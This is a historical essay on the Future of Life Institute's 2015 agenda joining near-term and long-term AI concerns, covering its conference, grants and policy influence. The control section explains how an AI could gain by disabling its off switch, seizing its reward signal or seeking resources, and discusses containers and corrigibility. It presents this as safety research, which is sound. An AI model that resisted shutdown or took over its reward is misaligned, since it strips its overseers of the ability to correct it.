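# The 2015 decision to join near-term and long-term AI concerns in one research agenda, and what came of it

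## What did the 2015 agenda join together, and why?

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and four others had founded the year before, published an open letter on artificial intelligence (AI). Its signatories wanted more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". Most of the detail was in an attached paper, the priorities document, which gave examples of such research. Some examples dealt with near-term concerns, meaning problems with AI systems that existed or were close to existing, such as job loss, legal liability, privacy and unreliable software. Others dealt with long-term concerns, which in 2015 meant problems with AI that surpasses people in most cognitive tasks, above all how to keep it under human control.

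The 2015 joint agenda put near-term and long-term AI concerns in a single research programme, and people have argued about it ever since. Some of those most worried about superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people across nearly all cognitive tasks) thought the agenda's breadth made its purpose less clear, while some who were most worried about present harms thought it should not have included superintelligence at all.

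Long-term concerns had little standing in the AI field when the letter appeared. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published his book *Superintelligence* only in 2014. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation in Berkeley that works on controlling smarter-than-human AI, estimated in *An Astounding Year* (2015) that fewer than five people had been working full-time on AI alignment in mid-2014. Alignment is the problem of giving AI systems the goals their designers intend. Near-term concerns were already familiar, since speech recognition, image classification and self-driving cars were improving quickly and companies were already selling the results.

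### A closed conference and a short letter

The letter came out of a private conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5. Conn (2015), in *2015: An Amazing Year in Review*, put attendance at about 80. The organisers admitted no journalists and let nobody share a talk or remark without the speaker's permission. They did not make the event public until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

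The conference programme, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), had much the same structure as the document that followed. Four three-hour sessions followed a morning of overview talks. Two covered the law and ethics of autonomous systems and AI's effect on the economy, while the other two covered how and when anyone might create human-level AI, and the "intelligence explosion", in which a machine able to improve itself could quickly surpass human ability. The document also reused the programme's joke that if self-driving cars halved American road deaths, their makers could expect thousands of lawsuits and no thank-you notes.

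Eleven people sat on the scientific committee, nearly all of them from the centre of the AI field. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig had written its standard textbook. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell had chaired an earlier panel on AI's long-term future for the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The three founders of DeepMind, Google's London AI company, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson were also members. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded the conference along with two organisations he had co-founded, FLI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival. Bostrom and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known voices on superintelligence, were on the programme but not on the committee.

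The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is an open letter of a few paragraphs. It argues that AI is advancing steadily, that the field has so far worked mostly on techniques without regard to their purpose, and that researchers should now also work on making the results good for society. Its plainest sentence is "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do." CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a news item of January 11, reproduced the text when just over 70 people had signed; thousands more signed later.

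The long-term research is in the open letter's attachment. The letter itself does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", or divide research into short-term and long-term. Its closest reference is the title of an AAAI panel, which included "Long-Term AI Futures". Someone with no opinion about superintelligence, or a low opinion of the idea, could agree with every line and sign.

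Russell wrote that attachment with Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, who held a fellowship on machine superintelligence at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. One surviving version is dated January 23, 2015. The AAAI's journal *AI Magazine* published the final version on December 31 as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The two versions are similar, but one difference bears on the authors' motives.

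### "Safety" and "ethics" in 2015

Today "AI safety" usually refers to a research community that works mainly on preventing AI systems from failing, being misused or escaping control, including in catastrophic cases. "AI ethics" refers to another community, which works mainly on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of deployed systems. Around the time of the 2015 letter, people did not yet use the terms to distinguish two communities in this way.

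"Safety" had a narrow use and a wide one. CSER wrote that "AI scientists and AI safety researchers" had signed, and gave Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, as examples of safety researchers. This usage treated safety researchers as people who worried about superintelligence and distinguished them from AI scientists. FLI used the word more loosely, calling the whole Puerto Rico meeting an AI safety conference even though economists and lawyers also attended.

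The term "ethics" was used even more loosely. In the priorities document, it covers how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of hurting someone against near-certain damage to property, whether autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war, and what professional duties computer scientists have. But at the AAAI's workshop on "AI and Ethics" that same January, Tegmark's paper was about "Friendly" AI, an older name for superhuman AI whose goals are compatible with human ones. Another paper, by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, was about agents that corrupt their own reward signal. A few years later, people would have expected to find both papers at a safety workshop.

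### How the two halves fit together

Russell and colleagues divided the short-term half of the agenda into three parts. The first, on economics, covers forecasting which jobs AI will automate and in what order, markets such as insurance and finance that AI could disrupt, policies from retraining to a basic income, and whether GDP per head still measures the right thing. The second, on law and ethics, covers liability for autonomous vehicles, machine ethics, autonomous weapons, privacy and professional ethics. Neither of these parts has a heading for algorithmic bias, although Russell and colleagues noted that the losses from automation might fall unevenly by race, class and gender. The third part covers computer science for robustness, which means that a system keeps behaving as intended under errors, attacks or unfamiliar conditions.

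They split the computer science under four headings and attached a plain question to most of them:

- *Verification*: how to prove that a system has certain formal properties. ("Did I build the system right?")
- *Validity*: how to ensure that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviour or consequences. ("Did I build the right system?")
- *Security*: how to stop unauthorised people from manipulating it.
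- *Control*: how people can keep meaningful control after it starts to operate. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

The long-term half repeats these four headings and has no counterpart to the parts on economics and law. So only one of the three short-term parts has a technical link to the long-term half. The agenda connects the other two through a broader claim, that research on AI's benefit to society must be interdisciplinary because it involves both society and AI. That claim is reasonable, but the connection is much weaker, since the pages on unemployment could be deleted without requiring any change to the long-term half.

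Within computer science, the short-term and long-term problems are most closely connected in verification. In the short term, Russell and colleagues wanted to build AI systems on mathematically verified software, such as seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof that it meets its specification. They also wanted designs made of separate components, so that guarantees about the parts could be combined into guarantees about the whole. All of this also applies in the long term, since a bug in the lower layers does harm in a very capable system too. The new long-term problem is a system that rewrites itself, which should check that an improved version is trustworthy before switching to it. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so it cannot in the obvious way prove that a successor that reasons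 as it does is trustworthy. Russell and colleagues left open whether this obstacle could be overcome.

The discussion of validity starts from a verification theorem of the form *if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ*. A system can have such a proof and still misbehave, because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong thing to ask for. The agenda's example of a wrong ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. The long-term half of the agenda takes up the same problem where the stakes are higher and rewriting the requirement is no longer an easy fix. A capable system that learns from rewards may find it easier to seize control of the reward signal than to do the work,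 and nobody can write out human preferences in full as a substitute; even a literal rendering of the law is far beyond present abilities. One suggested approach is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want by watching what they do.

The agenda's short-term security work defends against outsiders who break in through flaws in the code. Its long-term security work adds "containers" for AI systems whose behaviour people cannot yet trust, to guard against attacks by the systems themselves.

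### Control, from a car to an off switch

The agenda's near-term and long-term concerns are furthest apart on control. In the near term, a self-driving car that meets roadworks it cannot interpret has to recognise that it can't handle the situation, warn the driver, and keep the vehicle safe until the driver has taken over. Russell and colleagues called automated vehicles a test-bed for this sort of handover. They then asked more generally which decisions a team of people and computers should leave to the human, since human judgment is scarce and should be used where it matters most.

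The car in this example has no incentive to keep control, though it may hand over too late or explain itself badly. The long-term half of the agenda does not assume that a system will lack this incentive. A system selects whatever actions best complete its task. If someone switches it off or changes its goal, the task will probably not get done. Actions that prevent a shutdown therefore score better than actions that allow one, so the system takes them.

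Suppose a system scores 1 for finishing a job and 0 for not finishing, and its operators will switch it off midway one time in ten. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is at most 0.9. If it can disable the switch without penalty, its expected score can be as high as 1. That difference of 0.1 gives the system a reason to disable the switch, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive and it has nothing like fear. Russell and colleagues argued similarly that information, safety from disruption and freedom of action help with almost any task, so a system may seek these resources whatever its task is.

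They called systems that do not behave like this *corrigible*, and proposed looking for utility functions (the rules by which a system scores outcomes) or decision procedures that give a system no incentive to avoid shutdown or repurposing. In the example, that means removing the 0.1. This is harder than it sounds, because a designer who overcorrects gets a system that scores being shut down higher than staying on.

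Near-term and long-term work under this heading share the aim of letting a person step in after deployment, but their methods have much less in common. An engineer who perfected the handover in cars would have learned about timing, alarms and human attention, but almost nothing about how to keep a system from having an incentive to block the handover. A handover protocol therefore mostly doesn't carry over to the long-term problem, whereas a proof technique for low-level code applies to both without changes. All four headings cover both near-term and long-term work, but the amount of work the two have in common varies by heading.

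### The insurance argument

The headings show how both halves could fit in one document. Russell and colleagues gave a separate argument for spending money in 2015 on the long-term half, which deals with machines that did not exist and that many researchers did not expect to see.

The 2015 agenda's argument starts from the fact that some AI researchers were trying to build systems that surpass people in most cognitive tasks. Estimates of their chances varied widely, but few people would say with great confidence that the chance was negligible, because experts have a poor record with such predictions. Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction, and the Astronomer Royal called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956. A modest investment in robustness research is justified even if the researchers are unlikely to succeed,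 just as home insurance is justified even if a fire is unlikely.

Written out, a precaution that costs *c* is worth buying when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability of the bad event, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *r* is the share of that loss which the precaution would avert or make good. If *L* is enormous, a small *p* will do.

The document gives no figure for any of the four quantities, and the comparison with insurance hides some of the difficulty of estimating them. An insurer knows *p* from decades of claims, and *r* is close to 1 because a contract obliges the company to pay. For research on superintelligence both are guesses, and *r* could be near zero if the work starts before anyone knows what the machines will look like. The examples of Rutherford and the Astronomer Royal show that eminent people can be confidently wrong, but two hand-picked cases do not show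 how often this happens or how much good the research would do. The insured event is also ambiguous, because *p* is the probability that AI research *succeeds*, while the loss comes only if the resulting system then goes wrong. The document does not state that second probability.

Still, the conclusion is modest, I think deliberately so. It supports *some* investment, without stating how much, so a reader who thought superintelligence improbable had very little to concede. The agenda quoted a precedent, the AAAI panel of 2008–09, which reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but whose members agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable.

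The argument doesn't show how to divide money or effort between the two halves. It also has nothing to do with near-term concerns, so if it is sound, it equally supports a programme devoted to superintelligence alone.

### Reasons given at the time, and reasons given later

So why join them? The people involved gave several reasons, but not all at once.

The need for other disciplines was recognized from the start. *AI Conference*, FLI's notice of January 11, described the meeting's purpose as bringing AI builders together with each other and with experts in economics, law and ethics to find promising research directions (Galef, 2015). A few weeks later, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, argued in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that technical experts alone could not settle the questions raised by job automation, blame for self-driving car accidents, and autonomous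 weapons; lawyers, economists, policymakers and philosophers had to work on them too, and the public needed a voice.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also gave the clearest contemporary version of the argument from continuity. He reported that most experts put human-level AI at least decades and possibly centuries away, but he did not treat this as a reason to wait. He argued that society would become ready for the larger change by learning to understand and control the AI of the day, and by adapting laws and institutions to it. The priorities document gives a more technical version of the argument in its long-term section on verification, which opens by "reprising the themes of short-term research". Ó hÉigeartaigh's version is wider because it also treats the legal and economic work as preparation for advanced AI, a connection the document never makes.

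Later in the year, in the conclusion of the final version, Russell and colleagues reported that people had called the agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI". They said that they "vigorously contest" this, and called it the duty of AI researchers to ensure that AI's impact is beneficial. The January 23 version has no such passage and ends with a hope for AI that is robust, beneficial and "aligned with human interests". The rebuttal therefore looks like a response to how people had received the agenda, and is not evidence of why the authors made it broad to begin with. The friendly tone does go back to January, though. Both versions open with AI's unprecedented benefits alongside unnamed "potential pitfalls", and both mention the possible end of disease and poverty before any specific danger, such as unemployment.

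Legitimacy among AI researchers is the reason people now cite most readily, and the evidence for it is the latest. In December 2015 Conn wrote for FLI that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about AI safety before Puerto Rico and that essentially everyone there had signed by the end. That describes a result, and the motive comes from an interview Tegmark gave seven years later to the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris, 2022, *Max Tegmark on how a 'put-up-or-shut-up' resolution...*). He said he used to complain that people did not take AI safety seriously and that it "needed to be more mainstream". Then he made a New Year's resolution to stop complaining about things unless he was also doing something about them, and he said this was why they held the conference.

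Tegmark dated the resolution to January 1, 2015, which cannot be right, because the conference opened the next day and FLI had existed since 2014. He was recalling events from memory, and the error does not discredit the rest of his account. But the account explains why there was a conference, not why the agenda joined near-term and long-term concerns. Tegmark did not say that he and his colleagues added jobs and privacy to make superintelligence respectable. Something like that motive seems plausible to me, given the mainstream names on the committee and a letter that never mentions superintelligence. But the same facts fit a simpler explanation, that Brynjolfsson, Horvitz and the lawyers were there because they cared about jobs, privacy and liability.

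### The separate agenda

MIRI, which was at the conference, offered an alternative to the joint agenda in a research programme that dealt only with superintelligence. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI turned from public outreach to the mathematics of Friendly AI in 2013. When Nate Soares became its director in June 2015, he described the work in *I am Nate Soares AMA* as "technical problems of long-term AI safety". The programme did not cover labour markets or liability, or use self-driving cars as a starting point.

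MIRI compiled this programme into a technical agenda for the Puerto Rico conference, and Soares recalled in *Grants and fundraisers* that he had worked on six papers for it. They included *Vingean Reflection*, on how an agent can trust a smarter successor; *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*; and *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, on how to hold beliefs about mathematical facts one has not yet computed. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to start with existing systems and build towards those of the distant future, whereas MIRI started with an idealised, very capable agent and tried to find out which parts of the theory of such an agent were missing.

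The joint agenda included much of this. Russell and colleagues cited MIRI's papers on self-modifying systems under long-term verification, and those on decision theory and logical uncertainty under long-term validity. They wrote that further research could "extend or critique" MIRI's approach. The list of prominent signatories includes five people from MIRI, among them Yudkowsky and Soares.

MIRI did not object to having its concerns grouped with near-term ones, at least not that summer. Its director had travelled to Puerto Rico expecting to argue with people who saw no serious risk in superintelligence, but MIRI reported that he found a quick consensus that many challenges lay ahead. MIRI still continued its own programme, with a research team of three.

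## What support did the joint agenda win, and did the money reach the intended research?

The open letter gathered signatures quickly. It had about 70 on January 11, 2015, hundreds when The Independent published *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers*, and more than 1,000 when CIO published *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*. Press coverage probably helped. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, listed thirteen outlets that had run the story, including the BBC and CNBC.

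Russell and colleagues attached their agenda to the letter, which *AI Magazine* printed in the same issue as their paper. The magazine's editors counted nearly 7,000 signatures when that winter's issue went to press. A later preprint of the paper gives the number as over 8,000. FLI's page for the letter now shows 11,251, although a line further down still gives the older figure of 8,000.

Anyone could sign, but the Future of Life Institute (2016) said it checked the email address behind each published signature, filtered out spam and duplicates, and had a member of its vetting team review the entry. It marked a signature "verified" if it had also been in direct contact with the person or had found a public statement from them. The 11,251 signatories are therefore probably real people, but the checks didn't assess their knowledge of AI. The editors of *AI Magazine* noted that signatories described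 themselves as computer scientists, statisticians and economists, as well as artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals. Nobody has published a breakdown by occupation, so the total can't serve as a count of AI researchers.

The list of early signatories is better evidence. It includes Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known researchers in deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks and is behind most of AI's recent progress. The presidents of the AAAI and of the field's main international conference also signed, as did editors and founders of several AI journals. They signed publicly alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky, when few AI researchers had shown any interest in either man's concerns.

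They did not necessarily share those concerns. In 2016 the White House asked the public for comments on AI, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes Stephen Smith's reply for the AAAI. Smith urged the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". He also wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom had described it, and that false perceptions of threat should not hold research back. The AAAI's president had been the second person to sign the letter, which was consistent with Smith's reply because the letter never mentioned superintelligence.

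Smith may have overstated the scepticism. White House officials cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers saw at least a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040, and most expected AI to surpass people eventually. Either way, a signature on the 2015 letter is evidence that the signer wanted more research on making AI reliable and useful, but only weak evidence that they wanted research on long-term concerns.

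### Musk's $10 million and the priority rule

Elon Musk was an early signatory and already an adviser to CSER. On January 15, four days after the letter came out, the Future of Life Institute announced that he was giving it $10 million for research. He gave the letter as his reason. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes him as noting that leading AI researchers considered AI safety important and adding, "I agree with them, so I'm today committing $10M".

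The money funded grants awarded through an open competition. According to the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the first round would distribute about $6 million among academics and other nonprofit researchers, for projects of up to three years. Small teams could apply for roughly $100,000 to $500,000, and a research centre on AI policy could apply for up to $1.5 million. Applicants had until March 1 to send a short proposal, and those who passed the first review sent a full one in May. FLI expected about half the money to go to computer science, 20 percent to policy, 15 percent to law, ethics and economics, and 15 percent to education.

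FLI wrote far more bluntly here than in the letter, so applicants could see what it was worried about. It wrote that people's worries about AI included machines replacing humans "on the job market and perhaps altogether", and warned that creating human-level AI might be the last big event in human history.

Projects were eligible if they aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial, not just more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial even if it became far more capable. Applicants could qualify for priority by studying advanced AI directly or by working on near-term problems whose solutions were "likely to be important first steps toward long-term solutions".

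A proposal to study how a self-modifying program could check its own successor would get priority because of its subject. A proposal to help today's robots detect when a situation is unlike anything in their training would get priority if the reviewers believed the method could later help with far more capable machines. A proposal to find the best way to retrain lorry drivers who lose their jobs to automation would also be eligible, and might do more good over the next ten years than either of the others, but it would be hard to present as a first step towards controlling superintelligence.

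Under the priority rule, the competition still welcomed research on jobs or liability, but gave it priority only if it was likely to contribute to the long-term half of the agenda. In the priorities document, the problems themselves had been enough to justify such research. The rule turned the continuity argument, which Ó hÉigeartaigh had made in general terms, into a criterion that reviewers could use to rank proposals.

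FLI stated the rule openly, and Communications of the ACM, a magazine that most academic computer scientists know, repeated it nearly word for word in its notice of the competition.

FLI also wanted to fund work that would otherwise go undone because it was long-term, speculative or outside the mainstream. It told applicants that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor candidate for the usual government and corporate funders, and vice versa. Near-term robustness research often has obvious commercial or military uses, so this condition also favoured the long-term half of the agenda.

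### What FLI funded

Nearly 300 applicants entered. In July, FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. It held back the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for whichever areas proved most promising.

The largest grant by far, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre on AI strategy run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge. That was about a fifth of the money awarded, close to what FLI had expected to spend on policy. Four grants for conferences and education totalled about $449,000, or roughly 6 percent, well short of the planned 15 percent.

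Several research grants went to projects devoted entirely to long-term concerns. In at least ten of the summaries FLI published, the researchers wrote about machines at least as capable as people. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI proposed toy models of corrigible agents. Ramana Kumar planned software for testing partial solutions to the self-reference problem that Gödel's theorem creates for self-modifying systems. Bart Selman wanted to use computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to estimate whether superhuman AI is feasible and how fast it could improve.

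FLI also funded work with no evident connection to superintelligence. Michael Wellman planned to simulate markets full of trading algorithms to find out how the algorithms might destabilise the financial system. Heather Roff, who studied what "meaningful human control" of weapons should mean, wrote that AI in weapons was "not a problem for the distant future" but already a pressing one. FLI funded her anyway, so the rule expressed a preference and did not exclude such work.

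The best cases for a joint agenda lie between these. Owain Evans proposed algorithms that infer what people want from their choices while allowing for procrastination, impulsiveness and poor planning. Programs that make such inferences usually assume that people choose perfectly, so if someone put off a tax return until midnight, the program would infer that the person likes doing taxes at midnight. A shopping assistant could use Evans's approach, and so could a system far more capable than its users, which might otherwise treat their mistakes as goals.

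Thomas Dietterich's project was similar in this respect. AI systems normally choose the action with the best expected result, given the possibilities they know about. Dietterich wanted a system that assumes its designers have overlooked something. It would first rule out unsafe actions, ask people for help when unsure, and only then look for the best result. This is useful in a household robot, regardless of how soon anyone builds smarter AI.

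The economics grants give some idea of how selection worked for the near-term half of the agenda. Moshe Vardi received $69,000, about 1 percent of the total, for a project on AI and the future of work. Michael Webb proposed to study taxation on the way to a fully automated economy, in which most people might be out of work and high taxes on those still productive could discourage further progress. The priorities document had no long-term section on economics, and Webb's project came close to supplying one.

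FLI gave Owen Cotton-Barratt a grant to model how AI safety funding should be divided among projects with different time horizons, a question the priorities document had left open.

### Who judged the results

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker created by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, added $1,186,000 to Musk's money. Open Philanthropy said that Musk's share was capped at $6 million and that its own staff thought good proposals would go unfunded. The staff took part in the final review in June and chose an amount that let FLI fund every proposal the panel had put in the strongest group.

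Open Philanthropy itself was interested in long-term concerns. In March 2015 it made risks from AI a priority within its programme on global catastrophes. As an example of what could go wrong, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* describes a factory AI that turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. Open Philanthropy supported the competition mainly to draw people, money and legitimacy into a new research field. Its staff considered this the first set of grants meant to bring mainstream academics to the subject.

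They were pleased with the applicants and the selection panel, but saw one important gap, which was that too few of the winning projects were about deep learning, the part of AI that was advancing fastest. They suspected, but never confirmed, that pressure to keep budgets small had led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assessed the projects in more detail, a year and a half after they began. FLI reported that grantees had by then produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy used these figures only as a rough indication of how many researchers had come across AI safety ideas. The workshop count is generous because it includes workshops that grantees only attended, and neither figure comes with an estimate of what the same people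 would have published without the grants.

The staff also sorted the projects by how useful they seemed and whether they needed the competition:

| Group | Projects | Would they have happened anyway? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the growth of the field | 4 | No view given | Particularly likely to be beneficial |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Unlikely | Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself |
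| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some | Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded them |
| People and groups in effective altruism | 8 | Similar work somewhat likely | Some minor benefit from association with the other grants |
| Center for Applied Rationality and its summer school | 2 | No view given | Likely to be valuable |

People in the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of them worry about superintelligence. The Center for Applied Rationality teaches reasoning skills.

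The numbers in the table add up to 29, so at least eight of the 37 projects received no verdict, and more did if the groups overlap. Open Philanthropy did not say whether they overlap, but they easily could, since someone in effective altruism might well have run a policy project.

The staff most clearly praised the 13 projects in the top two rows, about a third of the total. They described only nine as work that probably depended on the competition. They had not studied any project in depth and had little confidence in these judgments. They were also asking what would help with long-term concerns, so a weak verdict doesn't mean that a study of liability or weapons was poor work.

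The evaluators weren't independent either. Daniel Dewey, whose opinions make up much of the assessment, had co-written the priorities document and helped FLI run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy. FLI's staff also read the assessment before publication. This would normally make an assessment more favourable, so its lukewarm parts are more believable.

### Safety work in name only

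Among the lessons Open Philanthropy drew, its staff had become more worried about proposals that are nominally about AI safety but let researchers carry on with what they would have done anyway, though they named no examples.

The priority rule made this easy to do. Almost any work on reliable software can be described as a first step towards reliable superintelligence, and one added sentence is enough to make the connection. Peter Asaro, whose project was about legal liability for autonomous systems, wrote that such systems would "supersede current capabilities", a phrase taken from the rule. His project did fit the agenda, because liability for autonomous systems was in the priorities document from the beginning, but reviewers could not learn much from the phrase.

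The small size of the grants made the problem worse. Open Philanthropy was surprised to find that many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. A researcher can use a grant that small to try something new on the side, but it can hardly change what a laboratory works on. It is much easier to use the money to supplement existing work.

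Much of the money clearly reached the intended research, if the priority rule is taken as the intention, because Bostrom's centre and the projects on advanced AI met that rule directly. Whether the near-term projects also count depends on whether they really were first steps. That was impossible to know in 2017, and papers and workshops are poor evidence of it.

### Washington takes up both halves

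The joint agenda also reached the US government, most directly through the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research. As Open Philanthropy understood it, the NSF programme director Hector Munoz-Avila contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then pressed for wording similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. Open Philanthropy's staff also suspected a link to an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but had no specific evidence for one.

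In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. The report drew on five public workshops and 161 written comments. It covered jobs, regulation, fairness, safety, weapons and superintelligence, much the same range as the 2015 agenda.

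The council's technology committee gave near-term concerns more weight than long-term ones. It agreed with most private-sector experts that AI as broadly capable as a person was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term and medium-term policies whether or not those fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and to fund research on more advanced AI and how to manage it.

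FLI had also relied on the continuity argument. It assumed that near-term work could serve long-term ends, so it favoured the near-term work that looked most likely to do so. The committee made a similar assumption but concluded that policymakers did not need to think much about the long-term ends. Some people focused on superintelligence objected to breadth for the related reason that it would blur the priorities.

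MIRI nevertheless called the result "very promising", because the committee had acknowledged the debate and recommended long-term research. The official White House report discussed an intelligence explosion and even cited a MIRI paper, which an organisation of MIRI's size could hardly have expected a few years earlier.

The long-term half did better in the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, a companion document on research funding from NITRD, the federal programme for computing research. The Computing Research Association (2016) noted that the plan had received less press. The plan quotes the priorities document on the need to decide what good behaviour means in each application, and cites it among its sources on AI safety. In a section on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", NITRD asks for research on self-modifying systems, confinement of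 systems under evaluation, and machines that can infer what people value, all of which Russell and colleagues had put in their long-term half.

That section, however, is a single paragraph in a plan that covers topics from robots to computer chips. In December, the White House published a separate report on jobs, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). President Obama had explained the difference in emphasis in an interview quoted by the World Economic Forum (2016). He said that most people were not spending much time on the singularity and were worrying about whether a machine would take their job. He also thought it prudent to watch for signs of general intelligence, so that future generations could see it coming.

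The White House treated long-term concerns as a subject for research but not as a guide to policy. A signatory of the 2015 letter who doubted superintelligence would probably have been content with that.

### The Asilomar principles

FLI held a second large conference in January 2017 at Asilomar in California, where more than 100 people from AI, economics, law, ethics and philosophy drew up 23 principles for beneficial AI. The principles again combined near-term and long-term concerns, covering privacy and shared prosperity as well as superintelligence.

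FLI published the principles as an open letter and collected 5,720 signatures, about half the total for the 2015 letter. This time it counted 1,797 AI and robotics researchers separately from 3,923 others. The signatories included LeCun, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Anthony Romero, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union.

The signatures on the Asilomar principles are better evidence of support for the long-term half of the agenda than those on the 2015 letter. Nearly 1,800 researchers in the field signed a text that openly dealt with superintelligence, which the 2015 letter had avoided. They may not have agreed with all 23 principles, but they must have known that the text covered superintelligence. Asilomar is weaker evidence that the idea of a joint agenda had spread, because the same institute organised it and many of the same people signed.

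### Would it have happened anyway?

All this support came after the 2015 letter, but the letter may not have caused it. At least three other things were drawing attention to AI's risks at the same time, so some of the support might have come without the joint agenda.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out the year before. In the AAAI's reply to the White House, Smith named the book as the source of the idea that most researchers doubted. Bostrom's institute sent its own reply, with four long-term research topics that it called "shovel ready". The book could well have brought superintelligence to the White House's attention without any help from FLI. It explains less well why researchers who disliked its thesis were willing to cooperate with people who believed it. A better explanation seems to be that they could sign a letter without endorsing the book.

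The effect of the letter is harder to separate from that of Musk's fame and money. Without his $10 million there would have been no competition on this scale, and the press mostly covered the letter as something he and Stephen Hawking had signed. Musk said he donated because the researchers agreed, and the timing fits. But he was worried about AI before the letter existed, and his explanation appeared in the recipient's own press release, so it is not strong evidence of what he would have done without the letter.

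Progress in AI would have raised concern even without the joint agenda. The National Science and Technology Council reported that the best error rate on a well-known image recognition test fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of 5 percent. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. Such results made both near-term and long-term concerns easier to take seriously.

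*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere, illustrates how hard it is to separate the causes. Both White House documents drew on it, and it described safety problems in terms that suited machine learning. Of its six authors, Dario Amodei had been on FLI's review panel, and Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt had won grants. The competition may have encouraged them, but Christiano and Steinhardt had signed the letter early, before the competition existed, so they were probably already interested.

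Open Philanthropy tried to estimate what difference its own contribution had made. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line when it decided to add money. After a year, six of those had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The staff were unsure how many of the eight had depended on the added money, because FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other grants. Amodei argued for 11 proposals in the first round, ten of which advanced and four of which won grants, and the staff thought that those ten would probably have dropped out without him. Open Philanthropy concluded that its money had probably made a relatively small difference to wider benefits, such as the legitimacy of safety research, because the competition would have gone ahead regardless.

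Nobody has made even this rough estimate for the letter or for the competition as a whole. The best evidence that the letter changed something is the NSF official who got in touch partly because of it. But that was only one contact, and it led to near-term research on systems that monitor themselves.

It is unclear whether joining near-term and long-term concerns made the difference, since FLI could have written a letter about superintelligence alone. The support from sceptics suggests that breadth helped. But FLI's call for proposals openly raised the possibility of human extinction, and nearly 300 people still applied within about six weeks. Some of them would presumably have applied to a purely long-term programme with the same money. How many can't be known, because the call was also open to people who wanted to study trading algorithms or liability law.

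## Why did people focused on superintelligence think breadth blurred the priorities?

Breadth probably helped the 2015 letter win over sceptics. But some of the people most worried about superintelligence later thought a field covering every sort of AI failure would lose track of the one they considered worst.

Part of their objection is that researchers may relabel work they were already doing as "safety," a worry Open Philanthropy also came to have after FLI's competition. The field would then seem to grow without anyone doing extra work on controlling machines that surpass people.

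Another reason was that a method may work only because the system is weak. If a chatbot gives bad advice, its makers can retrain it, and the chatbot can't stop them. Success with chatbots is therefore weak evidence that a method would work on a system that could prevent its own retraining. The field could solve many problems with chatbots without getting closer to controlling such a system.

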